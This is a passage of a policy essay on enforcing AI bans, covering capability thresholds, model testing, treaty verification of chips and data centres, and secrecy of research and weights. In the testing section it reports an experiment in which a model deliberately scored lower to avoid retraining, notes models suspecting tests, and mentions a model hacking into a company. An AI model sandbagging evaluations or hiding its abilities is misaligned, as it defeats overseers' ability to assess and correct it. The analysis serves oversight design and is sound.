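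### Whether AI already automates AI research

The first American trait, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, is hard to apply even with unusually good evidence. According to Patel, METR's researchers spent three months inside Anthropic before estimating that its progress had doubled in speed. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's own figure that, by August, AI systems were doing 26% of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

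Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still doubt that full automation is close, because expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Both sides may be right, since AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the new ideas. The legal answer depends on whether "automate" means doing the whole job or only part of it. Today's models probably do not meet the first definition, but the second would cover even ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

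"Greatly accelerate" is the easier half for a prosecutor to prove. Anthropic's safety policy describes progress as "dramatically accelerated" once it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and "greatly" is hardly a higher standard than "dramatically". The choice of measure still matters. If the 26% of work that AI does under light supervision took no staff time, and nothing else changed, the same staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much work as before. A regulator who looked only at the share of automated work would therefore see a modest gain, while METR, which looked at the resulting progress, found a doubling.

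The speed-up also depends on who has the model. Anthropic has expert staff and an enormous number of chips, while a hobbyist running the same model on their own computer would get very little speed-up. The bill refers to a system's capacity, so the hobbyist's copy would probably be just as illegal.

Schlangen bases his claim that the bill would outlaw today's leading models on the sponsors' press release, which described those models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". A court would give more weight to the bill's text than to a press release, but his conclusion is probably right. One trait is enough for the ban to apply, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July demonstrated the hacking trait.

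Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and many simple systems would remain legal. But if the permanent ban covers the leading models, the rest of the bill makes less sense. After the pause, the new department would issue charters to companies that build or sell advanced AI, but those companies would have few advanced systems to offer if nearly all of them were already illegal. Supporters who call the ban narrow would have to raise the level at which a trait counts, or accept that they are also proposing to withdraw existing products.

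### What a test can establish

Even if the law fixed a level, testers would still have to get the model to show what it can do, which researchers call elicitation. Better instructions, more time, several attempts or software tools can each raise the score. If a law banned models that scored above 80% on some test, the legality of a model that scored 70% on the standard set-up and 95% with better tools would depend on which set-up the testers used.

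A ban should use the higher score, because somebody trying to misuse a model would also look for the best set-up. But testers can never be sure that they have found it. Only a success is conclusive, because a failure may just mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A company that wants its model to stay below the threshold has an incentive to stop trying early, so someone else should run the tests.

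Tests can also miss attacks that a model completes only rarely. A model with a 1% chance of completing an attack will fail 300 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers who see 300 failures can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1%, but it could still be 0.1%, and a criminal who ran the model 1,000 times at that rate would succeed once on average. Ruling out rates that low takes many more attempts, which is practical for a short puzzle but not for a task that takes a model several days.

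A model might also do badly on capability tests on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the testing group Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and a document stating that a score above 50% would lead to training that removed the model's arithmetic ability. Its score fell from 99% to 34%. The set-up was artificial and the model is old, but a legal capability threshold would create the same incentive on a much larger scale, and future models would probably learn about it from their training data.

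Models' outputs also sometimes include a suspicion that the model is being tested. On its own, this is weak evidence that models hide their abilities, because the suspicion may not change how they act. It is more worrying in tests for traits such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. A regulator needs to assess a model's inclinations as well as its skill, and good behaviour in an obvious test provides little evidence about those inclinations.

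### When the result comes too late

Inspectors can weigh plutonium before anyone makes a bomb from it, but a developer learns what a model can do by training it. Under the American bill, the training is itself an offence if the model turns out to have a forbidden trait, so an honest company that tested its new model and found the trait would learn that it had already broken the law. Like the American rule on drug analogues, the bill therefore gives companies a reason not to check what they have made.

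ControlAI's draft handles the problem better because it would give developers duties they could carry out before anyone knew what the finished model could do. Ministers would prescribe training precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of the data and not rewarding the model for the four listed skills. A court deciding whether a developer had been reckless would consider whether the developer had ignored warnings or test results.

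Developers can also predict some results. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation. On another test, larger models had done steadily worse, but GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend. A regulator could reasonably require such forecasts before a large training run, but could not rely on them to predict a new and dangerous ability, because there may be no trend to extend.

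Testing a model partway through training is safer. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required new tests whenever a model's effective training computation had grown fourfold. By the time of each new test, three-quarters of the model's training computation so far may have come since the previous one. Testing at every doubling would reduce this to half. The regulator would therefore have to set the warning level well below the forbidden level, and stop some runs that would never have reached the forbidden level.

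Regulators could use a compute threshold to choose which training runs need this scrutiny, then use the test results to decide whether those runs may continue. That would avoid treating every large model as dangerous. It would miss a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold, so regulators would have to set the threshold fairly low and reduce it every year.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

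The large developers already set their own capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "high" and a "critical" level for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Models at the high level need safeguards before release, and those at the critical level also need them during development. At the critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

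An OpenAI model reached the critical level in cybersecurity in September 2026. The framework then required the company to guard against what the model might do inside the company's laboratories as well as what customers might do with it. That was a sensible requirement after the summer's incidents. But the framework allows development to continue once the company has specified good enough safeguards. The critical level is therefore a condition for continuing, and the company itself decides whether it has met that condition.

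Anthropic's threshold for faster research is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and the cause is plausibly the automation of AI research. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of the company, compared METR's report with Anthropic's policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Although the threshold includes a number, Anthropic and Cotra disagreed about whether it had been met, partly because words like "sustained" and "plausibly" leave room for judgement.

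It is acceptable for a company's policy to leave room for judgement, but this lets the company decide when its own duties begin. Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. The events of autumn 2026 support him on this, even if his own bill is no more precise than the policies he wants to replace.

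A statute could borrow the companies' more concrete descriptions and add a fixed score, a minimum effort to elicit the model's capabilities and a tester whom the company does not choose, all of which they lack. The regulator would need to publish enough for developers to know what the law forbids, but not the test questions, because developers could train a model to fail them. Examination boards handle a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and the pass mark and keeping the paper secret, and an AI regulator could do the same as long as it kept writing new tests.

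## Detecting forbidden AI development

A regulator can test only the models it knows about. Inspectors enforcing a ban therefore have to confirm that declared data centres are used only for what the law allows, and that nobody is running an undeclared one. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq checked the declared sites but missed the secret programme.

Someone who wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance of catching it where detection is worst, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out. If inspectors had a 95% chance of spotting forbidden training at a declared site but a 40% chance of finding a hidden one, a government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden site, so better cameras at declared sites would not improve the odds of catching it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten,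 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, finds that they concentrate on declared sites, and expects the search for hidden sites to fail first.

### What each kind of site gives away

| Site | Size and power | Supplies | Staff | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment plant | A large hall, possibly underground; modest power | Uranium and specialised machines, many on export control lists | Engineers with rare skills | Uranium particles that last for years |
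| Drug laboratory | A room or a shed | Chemicals with many lawful uses | A few people | Fumes and toxic waste |
| Biological weapons laboratory | Much like a vaccine plant | Ordinary tanks and nutrients | Microbiologists, who also work in medicine | Germs, which may have an innocent explanation |
| Data centre with 10,000 H100 chips | About 2,000 square metres; 10 megawatts (MW) | Chips from a handful of factories | Technicians on site, researchers anywhere | Heat while it runs; afterwards only files and records |

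A working data centre is easier to spot than a working site that makes drugs, nuclear materials or biological weapons. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on less electricity than a supermarket, whereas 10,000 H100 chips use as much as a small town.

It is much harder to find out what a data centre did last year. Uranium particles can reveal an old enrichment plant, but an ordinary chip carries no trace of its past calculations. Wasil and colleagues therefore think that inspections will probably need chips that log their own activity (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024).

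### How the treaty draft would account for chips

Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, each government would first have to locate every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s and move it into a monitored building within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. It would give the coalition a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and network connections, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work.

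Officials would look for undeclared chips by searching sales records, studying electricity use and satellite images, and interviewing people who build data centres. They could also offer to buy chips from small owners. The deadline looks optimistic. According to an appendix to the same proposal, officials would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 1,000 by the tenth day, but clusters of around sixteen only in the second year.

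New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Only three firms make the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to the building where it will run. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is developing its own supply chain, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

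### Telling use from training

Most chips in monitored buildings would keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish this from training new ones. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while a small group of chips can answer a user's question without communicating with other groups. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between groups of chips, which would let people use models but make large training runs impractical with the methods of 2025. They could also compare a building's power use and network traffic with its operator's account of the work.

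Inspectors can also check the operator's records of what every chip did by rerunning randomly chosen stretches of the work on computers they trust. If the records were false for 5% of the stretches, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This works only if the records cover all of each chip's time.

These checks have become harder since Scher and colleagues designed the treaty. Reinforcement learning looks more like ordinary use than pretraining does, because much of its computation goes to having the model attempt tasks. The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that coarse totals, such as the share of computation that goes to training, reveal too little about whether a party is complying.

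In August 2025, Scher and colleagues also judged that running the models of the time would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Today's models already speed up AI research, so inspectors would also have to know what the models are being used for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how difficult that would be.

### Interviews, informants and sudden inspections

Inspectors cannot enforce the research limits by counting chips, but they could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations, including former AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to interview. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tracking them all would be a much larger and more intrusive job.

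The treaty would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. People working on a secret project may share the fear of superintelligence that led to the treaty, and so have a reason to report it. Relying on them would be unwise, because the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons and still hid the programme's scale for seventeen years.

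If evidence pointed to a particular building, a member could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the executive council's approval. But the council would have to approve by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft names as its model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in that convention's first 25 years.

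The treaty would also cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. In 1963, talks on a complete nuclear test ban stalled partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. An article in War on the Rocks observes that neither number came from a seismologist, and that each reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate. The limit of 20 is also a judgement about how much uncertainty is tolerable.

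### How long sixteen chips would take

Scher and colleagues leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored partly because they are too slow to break the ban quickly. The time they need is

**10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)**

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, which is the proposal's figure. With 16-bit numbers they need four years, or five if utilisation is 40%.

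Newer chips are faster. The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that one Nvidia B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so sixteen B200s would need less than ten months. The treaty allows for this by setting its limit in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, so an owner could keep only six B200s outside monitored buildings.

This correction is incomplete because the B200 can also use 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles its speed again. If developers learned to train mainly with 4-bit numbers, six B200s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year, although each operation would be less precise.

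### Whether a large data centre could stay hidden

The next table applies the two-year calculation to larger clusters. It assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation throughout, which is generous for the largest clusters. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what an outside observer would see if nobody tried to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Visible from outside |
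|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | 3 hours | 4 months | A very large site with its own power lines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years | Unusually heavy cooling equipment for the building's size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 320 years | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container |

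Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most sites are detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building much smaller than that stands out. They cite a test in which software searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and nobody had hidden the sites. They cannot rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They add that intelligence agencies may do better than public research suggests.

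Electricity records help, but they produce many false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. More efficient chips will make the search harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) reports that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a cluster as powerful as today's 10,000 H100s would need only about 2.4 MW in three years. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better chips as well as better training methods.

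The row for 1,000 chips is the most worrying for the treaty. Satellites would probably miss a cluster of that size, which could exceed the treaty's training limit in under two weeks, so inspectors would have to rely on tracing chips. A plan that Miotti co-wrote in 2025 forbids only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the same cluster 32 years. A ban at that level is much easier to police from outside, but it permits far more capable models.

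### How many chips are missing

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Public information links 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but only 15% of the total to particular buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That remainder would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

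The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the United States and China, working together, could track down 98.5% of existing chips. This assumes that both governments compel their companies to open their customer records and let the other side join the audits. Even then, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents would remain untracked.

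American export controls are the closest thing so far to a trial of chip tracking, and the results are discouraging. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. One per cent of those 660,000, gathered in one place, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days.

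Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling to China depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Allegations in indictments and news reports add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central assumption is that authorities and journalists detect 25% of smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and combines the result with a separate estimate based on the number of dealers in China and their sales. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, so researchers agree that the trade is large but disagree about its size.

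A treaty should do better than the export controls. Reselling these chips is legal inside China, so the American authorities have had little help there. Under a treaty, both governments would be looking for the same chips. But if a government itself cheated, inspectors would again face officials who did not want them to succeed. Inspectors also could not detect a hidden stockpile by subtracting declared chips from a national total, because the totals are too uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the capacity available to China, including chips it rents abroad, at 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents.

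Trade records can still expose some of the traffic. Epoch AI noticed that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Nuclear inspectors aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). There is no tested equivalent for AI yet, and none of the three AI figures cited here measures the chance of catching a determined government. The 98.5% is a forecast about a scheme that no government has tried, the 25% is an assumption about smugglers, and the perfect score above 10 MW comes from sites that were in plain view.

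### Checks built into the chips

Chips that could report on themselves would reduce the need for inspectors. For example, a chip could show roughly where it is by using a secret key that only it holds to answer a signal. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. The check is reliable only if the key stays secret. Other designs would record what a chip had done, or shut it down if its licence expired.

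None of this is ready for use between rival states. Scher and colleagues expect that mechanisms able to withstand a capable government will take another two to five years to develop. The proposal cites an estimate that producing new chips with these mechanisms might then take another four years. Scher and colleagues hope that adding them to old chips would take only one or two years if officials were already tracking those chips. Existing chips need new software even to report their location, and owners can decline to install it.

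*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) says that checking AI work in data centres could become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes combines special-purpose monitoring devices in data centres with a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, where computers could check sensitive records without showing them to either government. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes equipment that could be added to existing data centres, but calls the design a working draft and invites engineers to point out mistakes.

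Until such equipment exists, the treaty would rely on inspectors on site. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, they could order the operator to switch the chips off. This method is crude but reliable, and it would give chip owners a strong reason to pay for better ones.

### What the British bill asks of computing providers

Companies already hold much of the information an inspector needs. ControlAI's draft bill would let the Home Secretary designate companies that supply AI computing capacity, starting with the largest. Each designated company would keep a register of its customers, how much capacity each one gets and, as far as the company knows, what it is for. It would also regularly report its total capacity and its largest customers. Every provider, designated or not, would have to tell the Home Secretary if it knew or suspected that a customer was using its chips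 for an offence under the Act.

Anyone who failed to keep or submit these records would face a civil penalty, and anyone who deliberately falsified them could face up to two years in prison. Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test AI systems without letting the company watch.

The duty to report suspicions resembles the one that British banks have for money laundering. Banks and other firms send the authorities more than 800,000 such reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. AI computing has fewer large suppliers, so there should be fewer reports. But a provider that rents out 5,000 chips for three months knows the size and length of the job but often little about the work itself. It would need clear guidance on what should make it suspicious, and the bill requires ministers to publish this.

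The duty is weakest for a company that trains models on its own chips. It would have to report its total capacity if the Home Secretary designated it, but it would have no customers to record, and any suspicious activity it reported would be its own. The largest AI developers increasingly own data centres, so inspections and whistleblowers would matter more for them than customer registers. The bill would give immunity from prosecution to people who report offences in good faith, if they had taken reasonable steps to prevent those offences.

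### Breakout time

Detection is useful only if it leaves time to act. Breakout time is how long a party that abandons a ban would need to produce the forbidden thing, such as the year or so that Iran would have needed under the 2015 nuclear deal. For an AI treaty, the condition is

**time to detect + time to respond < breakout time**

Leaving chips in place makes this condition much harder to meet. A government could expel the inspectors from a monitored site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, restore the fast connections and begin training. The training run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP within hours and 10²⁶ in about twelve days. Under the treaty, an accused government has up to five days to explain itself and, once the council has approved an inspection, up to a day to open the site. Half of the twelve days could therefore pass before anyone decides how to respond.

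If governments had destroyed the chips and closed the factories instead, a defector would first have to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues think that might take a decade or more, and the construction would be easy to notice. They still prefer to keep the chips, because destroying them would also end most of the useful work existing models do. To lengthen breakout time, they would gather chips into fewer places, where other countries could disable them more easily, and let the council limit chip production. They are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough.

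A treaty that caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP can reasonably leave chips running if superintelligence is still far off. Many existing models have already passed that cap without becoming superintelligent, so a defector that broke it might need years of further research, giving other governments time to respond. They would have less time as models improve, because a defector would start from its best model and could use it to do the remaining research. A treaty that began in 2030 might therefore have to remove chips that a treaty signed today could safely leave running.

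## Keeping dangerous knowledge and model weights from spreading

If a government abandons an AI treaty, its breakout time depends on the training methods it knows and the models it already holds. Supporters of a ban therefore want to keep dangerous methods from spreading and to stop anyone from copying a dangerous model. Both aims require more secrecy, so that fewer people read the papers and handle the files. This secrecy conflicts with inspection, because inspectors cannot confirm what a data centre is doing unless its owner shows them records that it would normally hide from competitors and that its government might want to hide from foreign armies.

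### Ideas that are secret from birth

Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, American law treats all information about designing and making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Most other official secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them. The rule covers even information that a private citizen works out without seeing a classified document. Scher and colleagues list American limits on publishing nuclear research among the precedents for the powers their treaty would need.

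The government tried to enforce the "born secret" rule in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had used public sources and interviews to write an article about how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine from printing it, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, a greater harm than some loss of press freedom. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from a computer programmer who had worked out much the same thing. The government dropped its case the next day, about six months after the judge's first order, and the article appeared that autumn. The lawsuit had also revealed that Morland was roughly right. No higher court ever decided whether the rule is constitutional.

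From 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, had a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience try to design a nuclear bomb from open sources. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible, which gave it reason to doubt that secrecy could keep others from designing a bomb. Few countries went on to build one, partly because a design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium. An AI ban would depend more on secrecy, because a better training method reduces the number of chips a violator needs, whereas no bomb design can work with only a gram of plutonium.

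### Bird flu and encryption

Two bird flu studies in 2011 tested whether dangerous research could be kept secret voluntarily. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not compel them to do so, and officials never found a workable way to share the missing details only with the health researchers who needed them. In March 2012, after the scientists had revised their papers, the board voted in favor of publishing both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

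By then Fouchier had described his results at a conference and reviewers had read both papers, so the findings were already hard to keep secret. American policy has since moved the main decision to before an experiment begins. That timing suits AI research too, because a training method is hard to suppress once a hundred engineers use it.

The encryption dispute was about whether publishing a program is speech. In the early 1990s American law treated encryption software as a munition, and putting it online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. A judge agreed the next year that code is speech, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges ruled that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which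 cancelled the ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but his case, though famous, is a weaker precedent because the appeal ruling was cancelled.

In 2000, another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001, a different appeals court agreed that code is speech, but still let a judge bar a website from posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because of what the program did when run.

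### What a ban on publishing AI research could do

A paper that explains a training method is ordinary speech, and American courts presume that the government may not stop speech in advance. The 1979 order shows that a judge may make an exception to prevent a catastrophe, but that judge thought the danger was grave and direct. The danger from a paper that makes training 10% cheaper would be hard to describe that way, even though many such papers together could make a compute threshold ineffective.

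Model weights are a better target for regulation because nobody reads them to learn anything, so a court could treat them much like the DVD program. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except those anyone could already download. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the courts never had to consider it.

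Governments have more freedom to impose secrecy on people who accept it as a condition of a job, a grant or a licence. The leading AI companies already hide their best methods from one another, so a licence condition would mostly require what they already do. Universities would lose more, because their researchers build careers on publication. Company secrets also leak when employees change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

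Under a treaty, Washington and Beijing would have to tell each other what to look for when checking for forbidden research, a difficulty that a national law does not have. A precise list of forbidden ideas would also reveal the most promising ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly avoids this for medium-sized training runs by having inspectors check for approved methods. A list of approved methods reveals much less, but anyone with a new, harmless method would have to wait for permission to use it.

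### Weaknesses that two companies withheld

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic practised this kind of secrecy although no law forbade publication. They announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and even the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to their models to stop customers and staff from using them to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

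Cryptographers normally publish attacks, because people come to trust a system after many experts have failed to break it. In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings do affect systems in use, which is a good reason to treat them differently, though the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

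Withholding the methods makes a result harder for outsiders to check. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a complete attack that runs in a few hours is extremely easy to check, because the discoverer can send the code to anyone. A subtler result may need a computer-checked proof, and experts still have to confirm that the theorem was stated correctly. Outsiders had neither code nor proof to examine, so they had to rely on conflicting official warnings. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of these warnings rattled markets.

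The secret needs to last only until people have replaced the weak cryptography. Newer standards that rest on different mathematics already exist, and the two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. It helps that this is temporary, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, and two teams have found them independently. A third may well do the same. No similar replacement would make it safe to reveal a dangerous method for building superintelligence. Every capable researcher in the world would have to overlook or conceal the method throughout a halt, which Scher and colleagues think might have to last for decades.

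AI also makes such secrets harder to keep. If an unreleased model can find a weakness, an equally capable model that anyone can download may be able to find it too. How long a method stays secret may therefore depend on how quickly powerful models spread.

### Why nobody can recall a model

When police burn a kilogram of heroin, the supply shrinks by a kilogram, and a bomb uses up its plutonium. Running a model doesn't use up its weights, and each copy works as well as the original. Seizing nine of every ten copies would therefore barely reduce what people can do with the model, as long as those who lost their copies could get another from those who kept theirs.

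Model weights are also quick to copy. A trillion weights stored at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a pocket-sized disk and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers only. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but people had already downloaded them, and a few months later the company released the next version openly.

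Protection therefore has to come before the first copy gets out. One method is to limit how much data can leave the site. Suppose a site sends a million users 10 kilobytes of text each (about 1,700 words) per day, for a total of 10 gigabytes. If its connection were capped at that amount, a thief who took over the connection completely would need 100 days to send out a one-terabyte file. The limit protects less at a site with more users, because it has to be higher, and it doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

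One risk is theft by employees. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, spent about a year copying hundreds of confidential files on its AI chips and data centres to a personal account before the company found out. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The files did not include a finished model, but an employee with the right access could copy one in the same way.

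### How far downloadable models trail the leaders

Many developers publish their models' weights, so the weights can spread without being stolen. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

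Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI, and calculates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier on hacking and computer defence. Mantell and Stewart reported that result in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026. The measures differ because a developer can catch up on common tests sooner than on specialised skills. All of them compare released models, so they leave out the stronger ones that companies are still testing in private.

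Open models lag closed ones by three to seven months, which is a short time for passing legislation. If a closed model crossed a capability threshold in January, people could probably download an equally capable open model by August, when a new regulator might not be fully staffed. The threshold would have to be set far enough below the dangerous level for governments to act before open models caught up. American or British law also could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, which is another reason supporters want a treaty.

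Restricting open release would hinder people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal. These models are small, and a sensible threshold would not cover them. Universities and small companies that study or adapt the largest open models would be harder to exempt.

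Open releases also usually reveal only part of how a model was made. None of the sixteen notable releases Mozilla examined included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A government could therefore keep some methods secret even after the weights were public, although people can still train an existing model further without knowing how its developer made it.

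### What a destruction order could achieve

Both bills provide for destroying a forbidden system, but the summary by Sanders and Casar does not specify how the new American agency would supervise this. Under ControlAI's more detailed draft, a convicted developer would forfeit the weights, the training data, the research records and "any copy, derivative, or backup". The court would have to order all of it destroyed unless investigators need it.

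An order to delete a model's weights would help a great deal if one company has the only copies. Anyone who wanted the model back would have to repeat months of training on thousands of chips, which inspectors might notice. Destroying the research records too would make retraining even slower, though the engineers would remember much of what they contained. If somebody has already published or stolen the weights, the order would punish the developer but leave the model in circulation.

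Nobody can prove that every copy of a model's weights is gone. An official who watches a company wipe a disk cannot tell whether it has kept another copy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete face-recognition models trained on customers' pictures and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. That is reasonable assurance against a breach of privacy, but rather weak assurance against extinction. Officials can lose track of physical stocks too. In 2014 government scientists found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a Maryland storeroom, decades after health authorities had agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories.

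ControlAI's draft has two further problems. The list of things to destroy includes the hardware used in the offence, and the court can spare it only as evidence. Read literally, the draft would make a judge scrap a data centre worth billions of pounds, even if the offender had only rented it and it could be put to harmless use. The court can also order destruction only after a conviction, and a complicated trial can take years. In the meantime ministers could forbid the company to use the model, but they might also have to order it to keep the weights as evidence, and somebody would have to guard those dangerous weights until the verdict.

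### Letting inspectors in
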